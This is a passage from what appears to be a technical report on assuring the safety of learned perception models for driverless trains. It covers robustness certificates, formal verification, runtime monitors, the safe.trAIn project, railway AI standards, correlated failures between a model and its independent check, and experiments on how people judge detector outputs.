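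Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that no test has reached may contain an unwanted function. But a neural network runs nearly the same calculations for every image. Thomas and Conrad point out that one randomly chosen image can therefore produce high code coverage, which makes the measure useless for finding gaps.

### Robustness certificates

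A test shows what the model does with one image, but a robustness certificate covers a whole neighbourhood of images around it. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define a certificate c for an input x as follows:

for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < c, f(x + δ) = f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's output and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. The certificate holds for every change below the certified size, including the worst one, without anyone having to test them.

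One way to obtain c is to limit how strongly the network can react. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves by more than K times the distance that its input moves. Suppose a network gives each class a score, and the highest score exceeds the next by a margin m. A change of size ‖δ‖ moves the list of scores by at most K‖δ‖. In the worst case, the highest score falls and its rival rises by the same amount, which narrows the gap by √2·K‖δ‖. The class stays the same as long as this is less than m, so the certified radius is

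c = m / (√2·K)

In an ordinary network, the provable value of K can be very large because the effects of the layers multiply. If each of ten layers can triple the size of a change, the bound for the whole network is 59,049. Developers therefore build networks whose layers cannot enlarge a change, so that K is 1, though this restriction can make the network less accurate. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues mention DEEL-Lip, a software library for building such networks.

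Such a radius may guarantee little on a railway, as an invented example shows. With m = 2 and K = 1, the certified radius is 1.41. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, which engineers usually scale from 0 to 1. If the whole picture gets brighter by one of the 255 usual brightness steps, each value changes by only 0.004, but the combined change has size 1.52. This exceeds the certified radius, although no person would notice the difference, and dusk, rain or a new windscreen tint changes a picture far more. The model will probably still classify the brighter picture correctly, but the certificate does not prove it.

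Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out in 2019, does not restrict the network's design:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on all of them and take the most frequent class as the output.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p for the true share of noisy copies that get this class.
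4. If p is over one half, certify the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

If all 1,000 copies get the same class, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so the train would have to use the vote in service. At 5 milliseconds a run, 1,000 runs take five seconds, which is acceptable for an analyst checking a few images but too slow for a moving train.

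Developers can also run an adversarial attack, which searches for a change to the input that alters the output. The smallest such change they find sets an upper limit on the model's true robustness, while the certificate sets a lower limit. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest using certificates in service too. If the certified radius for an image is too small, the system could use a slower method or ask a person. This would flag fragile outputs, but a wrong output with a large certified radius would still pass.

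### Formal verifiers and their size limits

A formal verifier tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input within given limits. This is hard because the network contains many units that act as switches. A common type, the ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network follows different formulas depending on which units are on.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One unit calculates max(0, x₁ − x₂), the other calculates max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the method can only show that the output is at most 2, and the proof fails. But only one unit can be on at a time. If the verifier treats x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁ as separate cases, the output is at most 1 in each,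 which proves the property. Each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 20 such units can produce over a million.

Marabou combines such case splits with exact reasoning about the linear formulas in each case. Its predecessor, Reluplex, became known in 2017 for verifying networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, calculates ranges certain to contain every possible value in the network, and splits cases when the ranges are too wide. α,β-CROWN also combines ranges with case splits, but it uses graphics processors to tighten the ranges and can handle image networks with millions of parameters. CAISAR, also from CEA, is a platform that lets engineers write a property once and pass it to several verifiers.

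These sizes are only a rough guide, because the difficulty of verification also depends on how much the input may vary. A verifier may succeed on a large network when the input is a single image with faint noise, but fail on a much smaller network when the input can be any image between day and dusk. For a network as large as the biggest one in the German sign experiment, present verifiers can probably prove little beyond how it responds to very small changes in single images.

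Formal proofs are more promising for small networks that work with measurements than for those that work with camera images. An engineer could require that a network for a points motor never output "healthy" when the points take longer than eight seconds to move and the current exceeds ten amperes. A verifier could prove this for every combination of readings in that range, which no number of tests can do. A similar requirement for a camera would begin with "whenever there is a person on the track", and nobody can write that as a formula about pixels.

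A certificate or proof of robustness therefore doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether the output is correct. It establishes only that the output stays the same for similar inputs. A model that reads a red signal as green can have a large certified radius around the wrong reading. If the model overlooks a rock, the certificate may prove that it will overlook the rock in all similar pictures. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer on the train rounds its results.

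Schnitzer and colleagues left robustness to deliberate attacks out of their case study because such attacks were judged very unlikely in the project's risk analysis. They concentrated on natural changes: sensor noise, poor light, bad weather, dust or drops on the lens, partly hidden objects and geometrical distortion. This priority is reasonable for a regional train, but it makes the usual robustness certificates less relevant, because they cover only mathematically small changes to the input and natural changes are seldom that small.

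### How limit monitors work

A manufacturer that cannot prove its model behaves well everywhere can at least try to detect when the model is outside familiar conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor in a study of runway detection for landing aircraft. The table adds drift tests, which assess many images together.

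| Monitor | What it compares | What it can detect | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain monitor | Measured conditions with the permitted ones | Too little light, heavy rain, excessive speed | Errors in permitted conditions |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | One input with the training data | Unfamiliar objects or image quality | Errors on familiar-looking images |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor | The model's behaviour with signs of past errors | Images on which the model is likely to fail | New kinds of error |
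| Drift test | Many recent inputs with the training data | Slow changes, such as an ageing sensor | A single bad image |

An operating-domain monitor is the simplest check, provided that someone has written down the model's limits. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a camera that inspects welds. Experts set a brightness range and allowed the picture to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and the part to be up to 5 millimetres out of place. A short conventional program can check these limits. On a train, it could also read the speed, a rain sensor and the position on the line.

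Railways now have a specification for describing such limits. *Safe.trAIn*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, reports that the project developed a classification of railway operating conditions and a procedure for describing them. Both went into DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in 2025. The institute also built a software tool for creating and managing these descriptions. The hard part is translating the conditions into something measurable. A program can check for "good visibility" only after somebody specifies, for example, the lowest contrast at which the camera must still show the rails. Dario and colleagues warn that limits for the whole system do not always match the limits that matter for the model. For example, a low sun can shine straight into the lens even in perfect weather.

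A drift test can reveal a slow change even when every image stays within its limits. A common one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares two sets of measurements and finds the largest gap between them in the share of values below any given point. If the test compares the brightness of 1,000 training images and 1,000 recent ones, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points would arise by chance less than one time in 20. An ageing windscreen could produce such a gap long before any single image looks unusual. Successive video images are not independent, so the program has to choose images from different journeys, or one grey afternoon will register as drift. If the railway then has to retrain the model, it also has to revise the operating domain, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe as slow and expensive.

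Uncertainty estimates indicate how reliable a single output is. The simplest is the confidence score that a network gives with each classification, but this score is often very high even when the classification is wrong. A better method is to train several networks separately and measure how much their outputs differ. If four classify the track as clear and a fifth detects a person, the system can treat the result as doubtful. However, agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct if all five networks were trained on the same incomplete set of images.

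Other monitors measure distance in feature space. A network turns each image into a list of internal values, called features, and the monitor compares this list with those of the training images. The k-nearest-neighbour method stores the training lists and measures the distance from the new one to, say, the fifth closest. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the average list μ and a table Σ of how the features usually vary together:

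d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

For a single feature with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a value of 160 has a distance of 3. With many features, the formula also gives a large distance to unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary. The check raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. Engineers set this threshold based on how many false alarms they can accept on familiar images.

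A model can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. For example, a detector may recognise a person in a carnival costume but miss an ordinary person in a dark coat. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They want engineers to judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches.

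### Measured detection rates

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, applied that standard to YOLOv8, the type of detector used in the German sign experiment. Their monitor, KGFP, predicts whether the detector has missed a person. It reduces the detector's internal features to a list of 64 numbers, does the same with a description of the same picture from DINO, a general image model, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Training made the lists point in the same direction when the detector had found everyone and in different directions when it had not. Two random lists almost always point in different directions, so a completely unfamiliar picture should normally trigger an alarm.

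Zimmermann and colleagues tested KGFP on 2,693 everyday photographs with about four people each. A monitor rejects some pictures, and the test measures the share of people the detector found in the rest. They set every monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar photographs and kept the same threshold for six unfamiliar collections, including sketches, tattoos and pictures taken in rain, snow or fog.

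| Monitor | Everyday photographs | Rain, snow or fog | Average of six unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |
| Distance to the nearest training images (KNN) | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Deviation from the usual feature patterns (ViM) | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| Unusual relations between features (GRAM) | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |

Without any monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the everyday photographs, so the distance-based monitors added almost nothing there. This supports Guérin and colleagues. KGFP did much better, but the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the pictures that KGFP accepted. KGFP's lead almost disappeared in unfamiliar pictures, and both KNN and ViM beat it on sketches. The averages do not support Zimmermann and colleagues' claim that KGFP outperforms the other methods by large margins in these collections as well.

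Many of these photographs show crowds or partly hidden people, so people may be easier to detect on an otherwise empty track. But 15.5% is far above the 1% that safe.trAIn allows. At ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate also means one false alarm every two seconds, unless the system waits for several detections in a row.

There seem to be no comparable rates from railways. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) presents a program that learns what a normal track looks like and treats anything else as a possible obstacle. This suits railways well because normal track scenes vary less than the possible obstacles do. But real pictures of obstacles on rails are hard to obtain, so researchers test on artificially inserted obstacles or on pictures from outside the railway. Detection rates from these tests may not hold for real obstacles on the track.

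### Can the subsystem judge its own conditions?

The answer to EPSF's question Q4.2 is largely yes for conditions that sensors can measure, such as speed, position, temperature and light level. Engineers can develop ordinary safety software to compare the measurements with the permitted values, and can use duplicate sensors where a single fault would be dangerous. The software doesn't require machine learning and can run on a separate computer.

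An operating-domain monitor cannot yet reliably detect conditions that nobody listed or that no sensor measures directly. It can flag many unfamiliar images, but the measured detection rates are too low for a safety function to depend on it alone. Even when the monitor correctly reports that conditions are within the domain, the learned model can still make errors. If the model misses a person on a clear day at normal speed, for example, the monitor would not detect the mistake.

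An alarm is also useful only if the train can do something safe in response. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a train switch to a safe state in a novel situation and send the data to the developers. On most lines, slowing down or stopping would be safe enough. But if fog covers 50 kilometres of line, every train there with the same camera will stop, and the railway will need drivers or remote operators to move them.

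### How safe.trAIn builds its argument

safe.trAIn had public funding and brought together technology suppliers, railway operators and assessors. Its perception system has two safety objectives. It must detect heavy obstacles, such as trees, rocks and other trains, that could injure the passengers in a collision, and it must detect people on the track for their own protection. Zeller derives the objective for passengers from the German rule that a driver must protect the train from harm. He considers the objective for people on the track probably necessary for the public to accept driverless trains.

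The architecture combines several components rather than relying on one validated model. Three object detectors use data from lidar sensors and a camera: one without AI, one with AI for objects in general, and one with AI for pedestrians and large objects. Another program finds the track in the camera image, while satellite positioning and a map help to locate the train. A fusion program combines these results, accounting for their uncertainty, and determines whether an object is an obstacle. Monitors supervise the components and the whole system.

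The project that has done most to validate a railway perception model in advance therefore also uses second sources and a detector without machine learning, which counts against the view that validation makes separate checks unnecessary. Thomas and Conrad, working outside the project, reach a similar conclusion. They expect good data and testing to bring a single learned component to the lowest integrity level or slightly above it, and want the architecture to provide the remaining integrity.

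The safety argument has five parts, which the project calls pillars:

1. Development processes suited to machine learning, with a check for each known weakness of the technology.
2. An analysis of how the different sensors and detectors compensate for each other's errors.
3. Evidence that experts understand why the system gives its results.
4. Tests with real and simulated data.
5. Monitoring in operation.

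For the first pillar, the project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels in the training data. A team breaks each concern into specific goals, sets a requirement that a reviewer can mark as met or not met, and chooses a measurement or a review to supply the evidence.

Schnitzer and colleagues worked this out in detail for the program that finds the track. Some of the people who label the track in the training images may colour only the rails, while others colour the whole track bed. The team therefore requires written guidelines, tests the labellers and has inspectors check a fixed percentage of the images. It also trains the same type of model twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately inaccurate ones. If the two models' performance differs by more than a set amount, labelling errors are a serious risk.

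The paper shows the method clearly but leaves the limits as symbols. It does not specify what percentage of labels inspectors should check or how large a difference is acceptable, because these values depend on the application. The yes-or-no requirements can look more objective than they are, because experts have to choose the values and it may be impossible to calculate how a slightly worse track detector affects the risk of a collision.

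For the third pillar, the project used heat maps to measure how much of the track detector's attention falls on the track. It also tested whether a model had learned certain concepts. "Vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" both mattered for the class "obstacle" and had identical scores. Zeller takes this to mean that the model responds to something the two scenes have in common. That might be an object on the rails, which is what engineers want, or a feature of the background. He adds that there are no clear rules for interpreting the scores.

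Testing starts with the model alone and continues in a simulated environment, then on the train's real computer and sensors. In field tests, the new software first runs in "shadow mode", in which it receives live data but does not control the train. It operates the brakes and motors only afterwards, on a test track. In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, the software company bridgefield describes SafAIre, a platform that evaluates models with standard data and measurements, simulates faults and signs its reports electronically. An assessor can repeat an evaluation and detect whether anyone has altered the report, but a reproducible result can still come from unrepresentative data.

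Fraunhofer IKS developed PROWL for monitoring. It stores typical features of every kind of object listed in the operating domain and flags parts of an image that match none of them. Engineers do not have to train it on examples of unknown objects. In Zeller's examples, PROWL flagged a shopping cart and a signal box, neither of which was on the list. It also flags people when important features of their bodies are hidden. The results depend heavily on the list, because PROWL can flag objects that are normal beside a railway, such as signal boxes, if the list omits them. Zeller gives no detection rate.

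### What safe.trAIn could not show

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, are candid about the gaps. They found suitable methods for many of the 22 concerns, but four remained without sufficient evidence:

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Proof that results from artificial images hold for real ones |
| Corner cases | A way to find the rare, difficult situations in the operating domain, and a reliable monitor for situations absent from training |
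| Uncertainty | Proof that the remaining uncertainty is small enough, and a reliable monitor for it; the project did not address this |
| Data drift | A trial of existing monitors on this train |

The project needs artificial images because real obstacles are rare, but relying on them weakens the statistical argument. Schnitzer and colleagues propose checking whether the model performs equally well on real and artificial images, and whether its internal units respond similarly to both. The first check needs real images, which are scarce, and the second can show only that the model processes both kinds of image similarly. Without better evidence, 299 successful trials with artificial obstacles do not establish a 1% failure rate on a real line.

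Corner cases are a problem because they barely affect an average. A model can meet the 1% target while missing every person who is lying down, if such cases are rare enough in the test. The project would need a monitor to catch them in service, but the evidence for that monitor is also missing.

Zeller and Schnitzer also excluded the concern that what the model has to recognise might change over time, because people will not evolve during the life of a train. That is fair for people but less so for other obstacles, such as electric scooters, which were rare near railway lines 15 years ago.

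The case study covered only certain functions and AI-specific aspects. According to Fraunhofer IKS, the technical inspection organisations (TÜV) among the partners prepared a conceptual assessment at the end. They examined the reasoning and the proposed evidence. Their assessment does not authorise a train to run or show that a complete system reached the 1% target.

### Railway and AI standards

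No railway standard yet explains how to show that a learned model is safe, so an applicant cannot close these gaps by following one. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software that replaced EN 50128, covers machine learning only in general terms. CENELEC, which is responsible for the standard, circulated a draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, in April 2026. Comments are due by 26 June, and publication is planned for April 2027.

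The amendment adds explanations but no new technical requirements. Its drafters considered AI standards too immature to justify relaxing the existing provisions. They name four problems for which "it is not yet possible to be confident that they can be solved":

- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying a trained program whose structure nobody can analyse
- confirming that the program has learned the right function
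- dealing with small changes that mislead the model, and with its lack of causal understanding

If a learned function needs a safety integrity level, engineers must still develop the training program and the model's code according to the standard. Under the draft, the learning process and the trained result also need further measures, which are not specified. Most of the other additions concern using AI to write and test software. Developers who use cloud services for this should record the versions of the models and data, and consider keeping local copies, so that they can reproduce a result years later.

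International guidance is more specific but not binding. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a study of hydrogen leaks, summarises the report's classification scheme, which has six usage levels and three technology classes. The usage levels range from A1, in which AI makes automatic decisions in a safety function, to D, in which AI is separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. Engineers can use existing techniques to develop and review class I technology, but the techniques only partly work for class II and do not work for class III.

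A network that reads signals and triggers the brakes would be at level A1 and, at best, in class II. A system that reports rail cracks to a planner would be unlikely to qualify for level D, because a missed crack can lead to a derailment.

The next step is ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. According to DIN's project page, Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI and will accompany existing safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ISO and IEC are also preparing TS 25570, *Information Technology*, on the statistical assessment of AI reliability, but it is only a working draft. Until it is finished, applicants and assessors have to agree on what counts as a representative trial.

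## Whether the check fails together with the model

A railway could put the model through one representative trial and the check through another, and still not know how many obstacles both would miss. In an invented example, a model misses 1 obstacle in 100 and a check misses 5 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss 1 obstacle in 2,000. If the check also misses half of what the model misses, both miss 1 in 200. Over 100,000 obstacles, the two cases look like this:

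| | Independent failures | Check misses half of the model's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both miss | 50 | 500 |
| Only the check misses | 4,950 | 4,500 |
| All misses by the check | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The check misses 5,000 obstacles in either case, so testing the check on its own cannot show which case applies. Calculations that favour an extra check usually assume the first case, while sceptics expect something closer to the second.

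The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(check misses | model misses)

The last term is the check's miss rate on the obstacles that the model missed. If the failures are independent, this equals the check's overall miss rate, which is 5% in the example. In the second case it is 50%. At worst it is 100%, and the check catches none of the model's misses, however well it does on other obstacles.

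Researchers often report a correlation coefficient ρ instead, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the two always fail together. If the model misses a share p of the obstacles and the check a share q, then

P(both miss) = pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

In the second case ρ is only about 0.21. That sounds weak, but it makes joint misses ten times as common.

### What can defeat both at once

Two devices can fail together even if they share no components. Suppose one in ten encounters with an obstacle happens in fog. In clear weather the model misses 0.5% of obstacles and the check misses 2%, but in fog they miss 5.5% and 32%. Their averages are again 1% and 5%. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, they both miss the same obstacle about 1 time in 540, rather than the 1 in 2,000 given by multiplying the averages, because fog makes both devices worse.

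Other causes call for different kinds of independence:

| Common cause | How it defeats both | Independence that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty windscreen | Both use cameras behind the same glass | Data from a sensor mounted elsewhere, a map or the trackside |
| Fog | It blurs camera images and scatters laser light | Data from a source that fog hardly affects, such as radar or a wire loop |
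| Shared power supply | Both switch off together | Separate hardware |
| Shared clock | Both match an image with the wrong position or reading | Separate clocks that check each other |
| Same training data | Both learn the same gaps | Hand-written rules, or data collected separately |
| Same wrong specification | Both lack the same rare signal aspect | Another organisation that works out the requirements afresh |
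| Same labelling team | Both learn from the same wrong labels | Other labellers with their own guidelines, or rules that need no labels |

A check can have all four kinds of independence distinguished at the start, with its own parameters, data, technique and developer, and still fail together with the model because they share a clock or power supply. Most checks remove only some of the causes of joint failure. The German sign checker, for instance, has no training data but uses the same camera as the network.

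Two suppliers can train their models on overlapping data without knowing it. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that companies often train on the same public image collections or adapt the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adjust to particular tasks. Public railway datasets are scarce, so two suppliers may well use the same one. A buyer should ask both suppliers which datasets and foundation models they used.

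Different types of sensor can also fail from the same cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin. Radar works well in fog, but dirt can impair all three sensors, because dirt on the antenna cover weakens the radar signal. Heat can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar. Mud on the front of a train could therefore degrade all three sensors, even though they work on different physical principles.

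For *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues recorded the same target car with radar, lidar and camera in adjustable rain and fog, by day and night. They used the recordings to develop a monitor that detects how badly the weather has degraded each sensor's data. A railway could use a similar setup to count the obstacles that all the sensors miss, but the setup would have to work at much longer distances.

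### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two separately written programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Comparing the programs protects against programming errors only if they rarely contain the same error.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same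 million random inputs and checked the results against those of a heavily tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the published rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

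One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times. A program from the University of California failed on every one of those inputs, although it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs overall. As a check on the first program, it would have been wrong every time the first program was wrong. Comparing the two could still have revealed an error if their wrong results differed, but with a yes-or-no output such as "track clear", two wrong answers are always the same. Another Californian program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the nine from Virginia.

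Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved more than one program. Several of the students who wrote the programs forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. Neither mistake came from the specification. Programmers may make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. In the second case, even testing each program thoroughly on its own would not make the remaining faults independent.

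The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method objected strongly, and the two responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misrepresenting their work.

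Language models now make it easy to produce several versions of a checker. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and 27% if the same model had written all three. Changing the prompt hardly helped. Joint failures were also more pronounced on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are often the cases a safety check is meant to handle.

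### Image models that err on the same pictures

Two learned models can also misread the same image. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often this happens in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, using pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 when both learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. Giving the two networks different designs made almost no difference. With error rates of about one in ten, a correlation of 0.58 means the second network misread about 62% of the letters the first had misread.

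Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. On the images where both were most confident, their errors coincided almost completely. On the most uncertain images, the correlation between their errors fell to about 0.25. Comparing two confident networks therefore catches few of the errors they still make.

Training the networks to make different errors lowered the correlation between their errors but also made each network less accurate. Showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different sides, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent. These experiments used small academic image sets. But *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which compared larger networks on unusual test pictures such as silhouettes, also found that changing the training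 images usually reduced shared errors more than changing the network's design.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven detectors in a driving simulator, counting both misses and false detections as errors. Their figures imply that two closely related detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, shared about 77% of their errors, while YOLOv8n and FCOS, which differ in design, shared about 45%. Independent errors would have overlapped by 20% at most. Choosing a dissimilar detector therefore helped, but even that pair's errors were far from independent.

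Studies disagree about how alike image networks are. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that networks shared more errors with each other than people did. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes such high agreement to biases in the networks' final decision step. It found a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between two monkeys.

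Even the lower figure is worrying for a railway. When two systems have equal error rates, kappa equals ρ. If two detectors each missed 1% of obstacles and had a kappa of 0.23, they would both miss the same obstacle about 1 time in 420, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. Kappa might be lower for detectors that rarely err, but somebody would have to measure it.

*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that all the models in a test of skin images misclassified the same 823 images, when chance would explain about three at most. The chance calculation assumes that every image is equally hard, so the result does not show that the models learned the same mistake. The images may lack the necessary detail, in which case a better model would not help. An image of a foggy track also lacks detail, and only information from another source can supply it.

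Language models may make more similar errors as they improve, which matters if railways use vision-language models as a second source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests. The two studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict, but a buyer cannot assume that two excellent models make different errors.

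### Most alarms can be false

A check that rarely fails together with the model can still be impractical if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, and that a check catches 95% of the wrong ones but also flags 1% of the rest:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct decision | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

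Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms (8.7%) are real, even though the check is good by most standards. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the correct ones produces most of the alarms.

If every alarm stops the train, the railway gets 999 needless stops in 100,000 decisions. How often they happen depends on what counts as a decision. If each signal counts as one and the train passes 50 signals an hour, it would stop needlessly about once every two hours. If each of ten images a second counts as one, there would be a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and few railways would accept either rate.

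The workload can be more tolerable if the alarms go to someone with time to examine them. At two minutes each, a maintenance planner would need about 36 hours to examine all 1,094 alarms, including about 33 hours for the false ones. This may be worthwhile if the 95 real alarms indicate dangerous rail cracks. An operator in service could not spend two minutes on each alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the check could flag only about 0.1% of the correct decisions. That would require a stricter threshold, which usually misses more of the wrong decisions.

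Requiring two checks to agree before the train brakes removes fewer false alarms when the same conditions cause false alarms in both. If the second check performs like the first and is independent of it, only about 10 false alarms remain, along with 90 real ones. But if shadows or falling snow make the second check repeat half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 remain.

An investigator has to read the alarm log differently, because decisions involved in incidents are not a random sample. If other evidence puts the probability that the model was wrong at 50%, an alarm raises it to 99% and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 5%.

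The second figure is misleading if the check can stop the train. The errors it catches then seldom lead to a collision, so most collisions come from errors it missed. After a collision, the investigator should therefore expect a log without alarms even if the model was wrong, and the estimate stays close to 50%. One dirty lens can cause hundreds of alarms, so the rows in a log are not separate pieces of evidence. Alarms at the same place on many different journeys are more informative, because they suggest that something in the scene is causing them.

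### What trials can measure

To measure how often the check fails together with the model, testers must run both on the same scenes at the same time and record each output before any program combines them. They also need an independent record of what was on the track. They then count how many of the model's misses the check caught.

A few of the model's misses are enough to rule out the worst case. If the check catches the first five obstacles the model misses, the testers can be over 95% confident that it would miss fewer than half of such obstacles. To show with the same confidence that it would miss no more than 5%, it must catch 59 in a row. If the model misses 1 obstacle in 100, the testers need about 5,900 obstacles to collect that many misses.

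Testers can collect misses faster by creating difficult conditions. Possenti and colleagues have published software with 94 routines that add faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings at four levels of severity. Testers should add the same fog to every sensor's recording at the same moment. If they choose faults at random for each sensor, they make the faults independent, and the test can't show whether the sensors would fail together. They also have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the line.

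This approach does not work for very rare joint failures. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving that a self-driving car's perception is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, because each could be far less reliable. With a correlation of just 0.01 between them, the number rises to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly, so using two subsystems does not reduce the testing needed.

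Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the failure rates life-critical systems need, and that expert opinion does not justify assuming it.

An applicant can instead assume that a certain share of failures is common to the model and its check, and calculate whether the design still meets its target. This share, which reliability engineers call the beta factor, limits what any check can achieve, even one that catches every other miss. By their own figures, Gleirscher and colleagues' three-module design meets its target only if fewer than about 1 in 1,300 of one module's misses also occur in both other modules.

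The beta factor remains a judgement, but an assessor can at least see and challenge it. The railway can also keep counting failures after the train enters service, though joint misses are the hardest to count because they raise no alarm. The railway finds out about them only if a driver, a trackside detector or a collision reveals the obstacle.

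## Whether people judge better with the tools

When a check and a learned model disagree, a person often has to decide which is right. In service, that person is the operator, who may have only seconds, so a tool is useful only if it improves decisions within that time. Supporters of explanation tools expect people to catch more errors when they can see what the model relied on. Sceptics reply that explanations mostly make people trust the model more, even when the model is wrong. Psychologists have tested both claims, partly with railway images.

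### How people rate missed persons

The railway experiments come from XRAISE (Explainable AI for Railway Safety Evaluations), a project at the Dresden University of Technology. According to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023), Germany's Federal Railway Authority funds it from 2024 to 2026 to study how explanations can improve safety assessments of AI. The participants therefore act as assessors, not drivers, but their task is similar to a driver's. They look at a scene and a model's output, and judge the output.

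For *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments, each with 33 new participants. Each participant saw 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Most of the images came from RailGoerl24, a dataset that Tagiew and colleagues produced with XRAISE funding. Red patches marked the people an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed all the patches by hand to control the errors. Participants rated the AI on each sequence from 0 to 100 and explained their rating in writing. They learned from an instruction video that the AI could only detect people and could not judge whether anyone was in danger.

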